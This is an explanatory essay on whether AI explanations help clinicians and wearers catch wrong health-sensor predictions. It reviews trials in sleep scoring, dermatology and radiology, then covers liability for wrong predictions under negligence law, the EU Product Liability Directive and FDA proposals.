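Zhu and colleagues suggest that an app should separate what it observed, what is missing, what the data weakly suggest and what nobody can conclude from them. For the 62-year-old, the message might contain the following:

| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Observed | The watch flagged an irregular pulse on Saturday at 3:40 p.m. It estimates that you slept 5 hours 35 minutes a night last week. |
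| Missing | The watch has no data on alcohol, illness or medicines, and it recorded nothing for three hours on Friday night. |
| Weakly suggested | Your nights were shorter than usual, and short sleep is sometimes linked to atrial fibrillation. |
| Not possible to conclude | Whether sleep had anything to do with the irregular pulse. |

This is longer and less satisfying than "Poor sleep probably triggered it", and some wearers would stop reading before the last row. The app could follow the clinicians' advice and replace the last two rows with a question: "Before Saturday afternoon, did you drink alcohol, feel unwell or take a new medicine?" The answer would give the doctor information that the watch couldn't collect. An app that asked only about sleep, however, would steer the conversation towards the same unsupported cause.

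## Whether explanations help people reject wrong predictions

An explanation that is incomplete, or that goes beyond the data, could still be useful if it helped the 62-year-old's doctor accept the model's correct flags and reject its wrong ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. To measure it, they have to show people some wrong predictions and record whether people reject them.

### Two rates and a comparison group

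Suppose a detector sends 100 flags to a clinic and 80 of them are right. One group of doctors sees only the flags, and another also gets an explanation of each. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Flag alone | Flag with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

The doctors who received explanations caught three errors instead of ten. They accepted nearly every flag, and the bottom row makes the explanations look successful only because most flags were right. Accepting flags this readily is automation bias, which a study can detect only by reporting the first two rows separately.

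The column for the flag alone matters too, because researchers who compare explained predictions with no predictions credit the explanation with whatever the prediction would have achieved by itself. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), for example, reports that people classified abnormal brain-wave patterns more accurately with help from a network that shows similar recordings. However, a gain over unaided work may come mostly from the predictions.

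Clinicians' opinions can't replace either measurement. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed clinicians about ECG software and found that they valued explanations but could do without them if the software was accurate. Neither preference shows what they would do with a wrong prediction. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a survey in which 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a language model's reports on heartbeats increase trust, but more trust is an improvement only when the prediction is right.

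### Trials with sleep recordings

Sleep medicine has trials that use real sensor data. Sleep technicians review a night of recordings, including the brain's electrical activity measured by electroencephalogram (EEG), and assign a sleep stage to every 30 seconds. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, gave nine technicians an AI's predicted stages, with and without explanations. The explanations boxed brain-wave patterns that technicians already look for and highlighted the stretches that had most influenced the AI. Each technician scored the same recordings both ways, with a break in between.

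Explanations hardly changed the technicians' overall accuracy. They scored 60.2 out of 100 with predictions alone and 61.3 with explanations added, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with less than five years' experience improved from 56.8 to 60.6, but there were only four of them. The predictions themselves seem to have mattered far more. On another part of the test data, scores were 43.2 without AI and 68.0 with the explained predictions.

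The AI was wrong about 121 of the 392 stretches. Hwang and colleagues report that the technicians detected 28.5% of errors both with and without explanations. The paper leaves it unclear whether this is a share of all the stretches or of the wrong ones, but either way the explanations made no difference. The researchers had expected explanations to help, because they assumed that a wrong prediction would often come with a visibly wrong explanation.

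The design of the screen may be part of the reason. To keep it readable, the researchers displayed only the patterns that supported the predicted stage. If the AI predicted light sleep, the technician saw boxes around the waves typical of light sleep, and nothing that pointed to another stage. One technician described seeing such evidence and going back to check whether their own reasons were strong enough to overrule the AI. Another learned over many cases that the AI mistook traces of sweat for the slow waves of deep sleep, and from then on inspected every prediction of deep sleep more carefully.

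Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. They asked eight professional scorers to mark arousals, the brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose sleep apnoea. An AI suggested where arousals began, and in some conditions the scorers also saw explanations, in the form of the AI's confidence and an attribution map. They received this help either from the start or after they had scored the recording themselves. According to the abstract, when the help came afterwards, performance was about 30% better with explanations.

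That 30% comes from dividing the scorers' result by the AI's own result on the same recording. In the table, 1 is perfect.

| | Scorers' average | AI alone | Scorers divided by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Review, suggestions only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start, suggestions only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

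The scorers' own average was only about 13% higher in the first row than in the second. The rest of the advantage arises because the AI did worse on the recording that came with explanations. When they had help from the start, the scorers did slightly worse with explanations. Each row comes from a different patient, so it's impossible to tell how much of any difference the explanations caused.

The answers that counted as correct came from one clinic's routine scoring, and the researchers had trained the AI on that clinic's scoring of other patients, so it had learned the clinic's style. When they used a consensus of all the scorers as the correct answers instead, the AI's help left the average score unchanged at 0.57. The scorers found more of the real arousals (84% instead of 69%), but a smaller share of their marks was right (44% instead of 51%). Kraft and colleagues conclude that the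 scorers couldn't reliably tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The scorers added many of the AI's suggestions and deleted very few of their own marks, and most added more when they had explanations. This looks like the pattern in the invented clinic, although it is hard to say what counts as a wrong suggestion here because the scorers agreed with each other only a little more often than they would by chance.

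A chart in the software should also have made the scorers suspicious. It ranked a breathing belt around the abdomen, the pulse and a belt around the chest as the AI's most important inputs, but guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG. The network may have learned that arousals follow interrupted breathing, or the chart may misrepresent which inputs the network relied on. Seven of the eight scorers were still willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

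No ECG trial seems to have measured both rates yet. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 review, notes that clinicians often treat attribution maps as reassurance and rarely change a decision because of them. Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, respond to Arends and colleagues' tests of such maps by arguing that making explanations reliable and making them useful for decisions are separate problems. Larger experiments on how people respond to explanations have used images.

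### Photographs of skin

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published two experiments that come close to the test described above. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes them in detail. Marzyeh Ghassemi co-wrote both this paper and the article on the "false hope" of explanations.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A neural network also classified each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right about ten and wrong about two. They randomly assigned each person to see the network's predictions with one of four additions: its confidence, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. Everyone judged each photograph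 with and without the AI.

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The changes are in percentage points of accuracy. Written explanations gave the best results overall but the worst when the AI was wrong, because people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The overall differences between the four displays could be due to chance. The gap in accuracy changes between right and wrong predictions was larger with written explanations than with the prediction alone, and this difference was statistically significant.

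GPT-4V rarely invented anything in its explanations. In one case the network had called a harmless but somewhat irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." The sentence was at least partly grounded in the photograph, but it still pushed people towards the wrong answer. GPT-4V had to justify another network's diagnosis, much as a language model may have to write a message explaining a watch detector's flag. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

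In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without help, the physicians' first answer was correct in 11.5% of cases. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy much.

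Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall. The evidence is weaker than it looks because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician who would have given a wrong diagnosis anyway copies the AI's wrong diagnosis instead, the score stays the same even though the AI misled the physician. To show whether physicians resisted the AI, the researchers would have to report how often physicians adopted its wrong answer.

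They did run a useful check by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more. But for part of that comparison, people counted as "deferential" if they never got a case right when the AI got it wrong. Someone who knows little dermatology will often meet that definition without deferring to the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had done worse before they saw the AI's answers. Expertise probably protects people to some extent, but these measures partly confuse deference with a lack of knowledge.

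Written explanations did seem to help the physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Knowing when to be unsure is valuable to a doctor who can order another test. But the comparison is with no AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

### How accurate the AI has to be

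The lay results make it possible to estimate when the AI's help does more good than harm. If p is the share of predictions that are right, an AI with written explanations changes accuracy by

13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p)

percentage points. This is zero when p = 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. Below that, people would do better without the AI. In the experiment p was 83.3%, which gives the gain of 7.7 points.

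The break-even point for the prediction alone is 14.6 ÷ (8.6 + 14.6), or about 63%, so the written explanations hardly changed how accurate the AI had to be to help on balance. They made an accurate AI more helpful and an inaccurate one more harmful. They beat the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A company could therefore test explanations on an accurate model, see accuracy rise, and never notice that its users had become worse at catching errors.

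The calculation weights all mistakes equally. In the experiment, most of the improvement came from harmless moles that people would otherwise have mistaken for cancer. But a wrong prediction can also lead someone to ignore a melanoma. If each mistake the AI causes is twice as bad as each mistake it prevents, the break-even point rises to 42.2 ÷ (13.4 + 42.2), or 76%.

For the 62-year-old, p is the share of alerts that are right. In the earlier example of a watch worn by 10,000 people, one alert in three was right. If people responded to its alerts as they did to the photographs, alerts with written explanations would lower their accuracy by about 10 points, and alerts alone by about 7. These figures are not forecasts, because people would probably trust a system less after a few false alarms. The harm also depends on the alert's content. Someone who believes a false alert loses an afternoon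 if it reads "you should have an ECG", but may spend weeks worrying if it reads "you probably have atrial fibrillation, brought on by poor sleep".

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

An experiment with specialists seems to contradict the results for skin. In *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The radiologists who received the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those with the short answer.

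The abstract concludes that reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors", but the two rates are less favorable than that suggests. Each range below covers cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it wasn't.

| | Short answer | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Radiologists followed right advice | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
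| Radiologists followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a short answer. They did better because they accepted correct advice more often and because GPT-4 gave them more of it. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly. Radiologists followed correct advice roughly 90% of the time, so that extra case could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain in accuracy.

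Spitzer and colleagues checked this in several ways and got mixed results. The reasoning kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage among cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, but that analysis left out many of the cases where the advice could matter most. The short answers often contained a brief explanation, so the experiment mainly compares about 190 words of explanation with about 60.

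Radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses usually followed its first choice even when it was wrong, and they were hardly more accurate than those without AI. This is the more surprising result, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, and a list should help them do that. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so people stop looking for others.

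Neither study found that written reasoning made people better at rejecting wrong predictions than a plain answer did. Written explanations made lay people more willing to accept right answers, and step-by-step reasoning did the same for radiologists. Lay people also accepted more wrong answers, but radiologists given step-by-step reasoning did not. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and could compare each step with the scan. GPT-4 also explained its own diagnosis in the radiology study, whereas in the skin experiments it had to justify another network's verdict. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

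### What an explanation needs in order to expose an error

An explanation can help someone reject a wrong prediction only if it tends to look worse when the prediction is wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 predictions are wrong, and explanations look flawed for 12 of those 20 and for 8 of the 80 correct ones. Of the 20 predictions with flawed explanations, 12 are wrong, so a doctor who sees a flaw knows the prediction has a 60% chance of being wrong. If the explanation looks sound, the chance is 8 in 80, or 10%. But if a fluent model writes an equally convincing explanation every time, the chance stays at 20%, and reading the explanation makes the doctor more confident without helping them tell which predictions are wrong.

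*Fool Me Once?* (2024) supports this account. In a simulated clinical setting, written explanations led to severe overreliance, though they could help when people also saw a visual explanation. Explanations were most useful when the explanation and the advice were either both correct or both wrong. The radiologists advised by GPT-4 were not very sensitive to whether its explanations were correct. When its reasoning led to the right diagnosis, they followed it 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% if it was not.

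Even an explanation that exposes a fault may not help if the reader misses it. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. The models had a built-in bias, and heat maps showed what they had used. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that biased predictions with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points and that the explanations failed to help them recognise the bias. The heat maps didn't prevent the loss of accuracy, though this doesn't mean they caused it. The result counts against the idea that a doctor at the bedside will notice when a model relies on a shortcut.

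Explanations sometimes help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% diagnostic accuracy with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when the AI also explained them in dermatologists' own clinical terms. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain was small, and it could come from accepting more right predictions rather than rejecting more wrong ones. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations also raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested several levels of explanation with 28 clinicians who deal with breast cancer and found that adding more detail did not always improve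 trust or accuracy.

### When the user can't read the signal

Everyone in the image experiments could look at the image. A radiologist who reads that a mass is in the right eye can check the scan, and even a lay person can see whether a mole is lopsided. The 62-year-old's doctor usually can't check a pulse wave from a wrist by eye, so the image results apply only partly to sensor data.

The harm to lay people probably carries over. They followed wrong explanations even when they could see the evidence, and it's hard to see why hiding it would make them more careful. The physicians' apparent resilience is less likely to carry over, because it supposedly comes from comparing the explanation with what they can see and already know. A doctor who reads about irregular gaps between pulses still knows how common atrial fibrillation is at 62 and what the patient has complained of, but can't see the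 gaps, and on that point is closer to the lay participants than to the radiologists.

In the sleep trials, technicians who read brain waves for a living, and who had the waves on the screen, caught no more errors with explanations than without. People who can't read the signal probably won't do better with the same kind of explanation.

People might reject more wrong predictions if the explanation gave them something to check outside the recording. If the message says that the flag came from 3:40 on Saturday afternoon, the wearer can remember digging in the garden with a loose strap, without having to read a pulse wave. Participants in the skin experiments had no such information, since they saw only a photograph, without the patient's age or history. This kind of explanation could therefore work better than these trials suggest, provided that it correctly identifies the hour that the prediction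 depended on. This remains a guess until somebody tests it with wrong flags.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Many researchers now think that when people see an AI's answer matters as much as the explanation. Xu and colleagues had half of their participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and showed the other half the answer first. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer first led to worse results for both lay people and physicians. Among physicians given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's.

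The evidence for this recommendation is mixed. By the end of the experiment, after everyone had looked at each photograph twice, the two orders produced about the same overall accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues also cite evidence against it from research on diagnostic software, where suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Both findings could be true, because people who have already made up their minds may ignore advice whether it is right or wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the advice is right.

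In Kraft and colleagues' sleep study, scorers counted arousals most accurately when they worked alone first and then reviewed the AI's suggestions with explanations. Their median accuracy was 86%, compared with 80% when they reviewed suggestions without explanations and 74% when they had explained suggestions from the start. The conditions used different patients, so this comparison is doubtful too. Reviewing the suggestions afterwards also took longer, and most scorers preferred help from the start, so a busy clinic might drop the separate review.

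Other remedies try to make errors easier to notice. Hwang and colleagues suggest marking predictions the model is uncertain about. Xu and colleagues propose asking for a second human opinion when the AI's answer substantially changes a clinician's first assessment, and giving lay people similar images instead of a persuasive story. In their experiment, though, lay people were also worse at rejecting wrong predictions with similar images than with the prediction alone. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes warn people not to rely heavily on its answer. People soon learn to ignore a warning that always appears, so this would help only if the warning appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

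The 62-year-old's doctor can't make an independent diagnosis from the pulse wave, but can write down how likely atrial fibrillation seems from the patient's age, symptoms and history before reading the explanation. Similarly, the app could ask the wearer what they were doing on Saturday afternoon and whether the strap was tight, and only then show which hour led to the flag. If it showed the hour first, a frightened wearer might persuade themselves that the strap had been loose. A company could test both orders on stored recordings with a simultaneous ECG, and count how many correct flags people accept and how many wrong ones they reject.

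## Who answers for a wrong prediction

People will sometimes accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, whatever explanations a system offers, and a patient may be harmed. Suppose the 62-year-old does have atrial fibrillation. In one case, the detector raises no flag, the language model attributes a fluttering heartbeat to poor sleep, the doctor agrees, and the patient has a stroke. In another, the detector correctly flags the condition, but the doctor dismisses the flag because of the loose strap and the gardening, and the patient still has a stroke.

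The family may want someone to give reasons, take the blame or pay compensation. People call all three accountability, but they depend to different degrees on an explanation of the model.

A doctor can give reasons for their own decision without knowing how the model reached its prediction, for instance by citing how well the model performed in testing. But if the model misses a disorder, the patient's family could learn why only from a faithful explanation of the prediction.

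Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. A company that never tested its detector on people over 60 is to blame for that choice, even if nobody can explain why the detector missed a patient's condition. An explanation can still strengthen the case against the company, for example by showing that the detector had learned heart rate instead of rhythm and that ordinary checks would have exposed the error.

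Compensation is the part of accountability that depends least on explaining why a prediction was wrong. New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for many injuries from medical treatment without proof of fault, and a country could cover injuries from AI the same way. But a public fund gives the company that makes the detector little reason to fix it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". The argument runs roughly like this:

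1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine gets its behaviour from data and experience, so its makers can't fully predict or control it.
3. Its operators can't either.
4. The machine itself can't bear responsibility.
5. So for some of the harm it does, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

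The second premise is most convincing for machines that keep learning while people use them. A watch's detector normally stays the same between updates, so the company can measure its error rate before release. The company can expect the detector to miss about two in every 100 people with the disorder, though it can't predict which ones. Drug companies are in much the same position with side effects, and few people think that excuses them from testing and warning. The first premise therefore seems too demanding, at least if it requires knowledge of each error. Language models fit the argument better, because nobody can test every question a wearer might ask.

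Somebody could accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this in 2015 for military robots, where a person of high enough rank would agree beforehand to answer for whatever the robot did. A hospital's medical director could do the same for a detector. This works better for compensation, which the hospital can insure against, than for blame. A director who checked the test results and monitored the system has done nothing wrong when it misses a patient, even after agreeing to answer for it. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in such a case, as with many harms in medicine already. The worrying cases are those where someone could have done better but nobody can tell because the model is opaque.

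Clinicians already answer for tests they can't explain. Few could describe the chemistry of the blood test they use to look for a heart attack, but they are responsible for ordering it when they should and acting sensibly on the result, while the laboratory is responsible for running it properly. That division of responsibility suits a detector with published error rates. It suits a language model answering open-ended questions about somebody's week less well, because a laboratory regularly checks its analyser against samples with known values, and there is no obvious equivalent for such questions. Doctors using the model this way need a means of checking its answers more than they need an explanation of them.

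### Blame without control

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The operator protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The 62-year-old's doctor could easily end up in that position, because hospital policy may require a doctor to review every flag even though hardly any doctor can read the pulse wave behind it.

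An explanation could make this worse. If the message came with reasons and the doctor approved it, a lawyer can argue that the doctor had everything they needed to spot the mistake. But technicians in Hwang and colleagues' sleep trial caught no more errors with explanations than without, even though they could read the signal.

In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when they also learned the AI's error rate. Online participants reading a short story may judge differently from a jury, and the cases involved scans rather than sensor data. Still, the result suggests that published error rates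 can protect a doctor who overrides an AI, even when nobody explains the AI's output.

The American Medical Association (AMA) reported in 2025 that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI, and it wants limits on their liability for the AI's errors. In an interview with TechNation, the association's Jesse Ehrenfeld objected to proposals that would put liability for an algorithm's output solely on the end user. According to an AMA summary of American anti-discrimination rules, physicians must already make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor might meet that duty by asking how well an oxygen sensor works on dark skin, which can be answered with test results by skin tone, without an explanation of the algorithm.

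### Negligence when the doctor follows or overrides

To win a negligence claim against a doctor, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and caused the harm by doing so. The court judges what the doctor did, not how the model computed its answer. The table shows how this might apply to the 62-year-old.

| What happened | Claim against the doctor | Claim against the company |
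|---|---|---|
| The doctor accepts a wrong reassurance, orders no ECG, and the patient has a stroke | Strong if a reasonable doctor would have ordered an ECG for those symptoms anyway | Depends on whether the system misses more cases than it should, or the company oversold it |
| The doctor prescribes a blood thinner on a false flag alone, and the patient bleeds | Strong, because a reasonable doctor would normally confirm the disorder with an ECG first | Weak if the instructions said to confirm it |
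| The doctor overrides a correct flag, and the patient has a stroke | Depends on the doctor's reasons and on whether skipping a cheap test was sensible | Weak, because the output was right |

The claims against the doctor depend mostly on the missing ECG. In the first and last rows, the patient would also have to show that treatment would probably have prevented the stroke. Blood thinners prevent roughly two in three strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, so the patient can often show this, though it is harder if the stroke came soon after the appointment.

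An explanation helps the doctor most in the case in the last row, if it correctly traces the flag to the hour of gardening. A court might still ask why the doctor didn't order an ECG.

The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that these rules encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. A doctor who follows unusual advice takes a legal risk if the treatment goes wrong, even when the advice was more likely to help the patient. This incentive is fairly harmless when a device flags an irregular pulse, because the usual response is a cheap test. It would do more damage if a model were better than doctors at choosing treatments.

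In many American states, a patient who sues the company over a defective product design has to point to a feasible safer design. That is difficult with a neural network whose workings nobody understands, although an earlier version that caught the same case would be a good candidate. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product. For devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many claims under state law. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, where companies have much less of this protection.

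### What courts have decided

Courts have had few chances to apply any of this to clinical AI. In a 2024 review, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found 51 American decisions about physical injuries involving software, and most concerned conventional programs. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, a federal appeals court in 2022 revived a claim that a hospital software company's badly designed ordering screen had misled a doctor about what care was in place. Anyone can look at a screen and judge whether it is confusing, so the case offers little guidance on faults inside a neural network.

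A small Canadian case is more informative about language, although it is not about medicine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Nobody had to explain why the chatbot gave the wrong information. A patient would have a harder claim, since they would also have to prove that the wrong information led to their injury.

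There seems to be no clear precedent yet on who pays when a doctor relies on a wrong prediction from a diagnostic model.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

European patients will soon find it easier to claim compensation under Directive 2024/2853, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after that date, so the 1985 rules still cover a watch sold earlier.

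Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Software counts as a product, including AI that runs on a company's servers. The preamble also mentions health-monitoring services that depend on a device's sensors, and a manufacturer that controls such a service can be liable for it. A doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient, and the company can't exclude its liability in the terms of use.

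The usual difficulty is proof, because the company has the evidence and the patient has a stroke. The Directive deals with this in two ways. If the patient presents enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume certain things in the patient's favour:

- **Withheld evidence:** if the company fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes a defect.
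- **Broken safety rules:** it also presumes a defect if the product violated mandatory rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- **Obvious malfunction:** the same applies if the product plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use and caused the damage.
- **Typical damage:** if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Excessive difficulty:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely.

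The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The preamble's example for the last one is a patient who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. That patient doesn't have to explain what makes the system hard to understand.

### How a presumption can replace an explanation

Suppose the detector raised no flag, and an ECG after the stroke revealed atrial fibrillation. The court orders the company to disclose its test results, which show that an update cut the detector's sensitivity from 98% to 80%, as in the earlier example, so that it misses 20 people in 100 with the disorder instead of two. If the new version also misses the two that the old one missed, the update accounts for

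(20 − 2) ÷ 20 = 90%

of the misses. It is therefore likely that the old version would have caught the 62-year-old. If the court accepts that the detector was defective and that the patient couldn't reasonably prove more, it can presume the link. The company can respond by running the stored recording through the old version and showing that it would have missed this patient too. Nobody has to explain either version, and the job of investigating falls to the party with the software.

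This works only if sensitivity fell fairly sharply. If it had fallen only from 98% to 97%, the update would account for one miss in three, and the patient would need other evidence, such as that same rerun of the recording.

The Directive doesn't cover every mistake either. A detector that performs as well as its maker stated will still miss some people, and a miss alone doesn't prove a defect. Most people aren't entitled to expect perfect detection, although lawyers might argue that a product meant to prevent strokes has failed at its purpose, which the Directive tells courts to consider. A company may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A model's opacity shouldn't help that defence much when an ordinary test would have revealed the drop in sensitivity.

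Language models raise a further problem because the Directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the Court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that its model's statement "Poor sleep probably triggered it" is also just information. The two cases are probably different, though the courts will have to settle the question, because a newspaper only carries advice, whereas the function of software that interprets somebody's pulse is to generate it.

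The Directive also leaves claims against doctors and hospitals to national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What American provider groups asked the FDA to do

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency also asked what responsibility health systems have after they start using a tool, and what to expect of vendors that don't own the foundation model, the general-purpose model inside their product. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments.

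Provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The American Hospital Association sent the FDA its own recommendations on 19 October (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026). It wants the agency to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it, which in some rural areas means months of waiting or no care.

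The providers' argument is convincing for faults inside the product, because only the company can compare versions, rerun its tests or look at the parameters. The argument is less convincing for faults in how people use the product, because a hospital decides which patients it monitors and how much time its staff have to respond.

Hall Render (2026) points out that even the company selling a device may have limited access to information about its foundation model, although the model can affect what the product refuses to answer and how well the company can keep track of versions. According to Covington (2026), the FDA's position is that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device. The agency also asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in someone else's model. One idea is to let a model's developer voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, but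 Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that companies selling devices would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves. A watch company could therefore be responsible for a model that it didn't build and can't explain. That is fair if the company chose to sell the product, and it gives the company a reason to demand notice of changes from its supplier.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has members that include device makers and companies that supply foundation models. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), dated 19 October, therefore comes closest to giving the developers' side of the argument, although it doesn't reply directly to the providers. The Chamber supports assessing devices by their independence and potential harm, but it wants the assessment to consider whether a person reviews the output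 before a clinical decision and how qualified that person is.

It would be sensible for the FDA to relax its demands on a company because a doctor reviews the output, if the doctor can catch the mistakes. A doctor who orders an ECG after every flag makes false flags much less dangerous. But a doctor can't do much about a flag that never appears, and has little chance of catching an error in a pulse wave. If the FDA relaxed its demands in those cases, the doctor would become the crumple zone that Elish described, taking the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

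The FDA mainly decides what companies may sell and on what evidence. State law largely governs who must compensate a patient harmed by a wrong prediction, so the FDA can't settle that question. Clearer duties for developers would still help patients, who could use a breach as evidence in court.

### When the patient brings the model's account

Many people who wear health sensors will ask a consumer chatbot about their week's readings before they see a doctor, and will bring its answer to the appointment. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, a June 2026 viewpoint by Xie, Liu and Liu, warns that this can diffuse accountability, because the clinic doesn't control the advice. The doctor didn't choose the model, the hospital didn't approve it, and its maker may have said that it wasn't for diagnosis.

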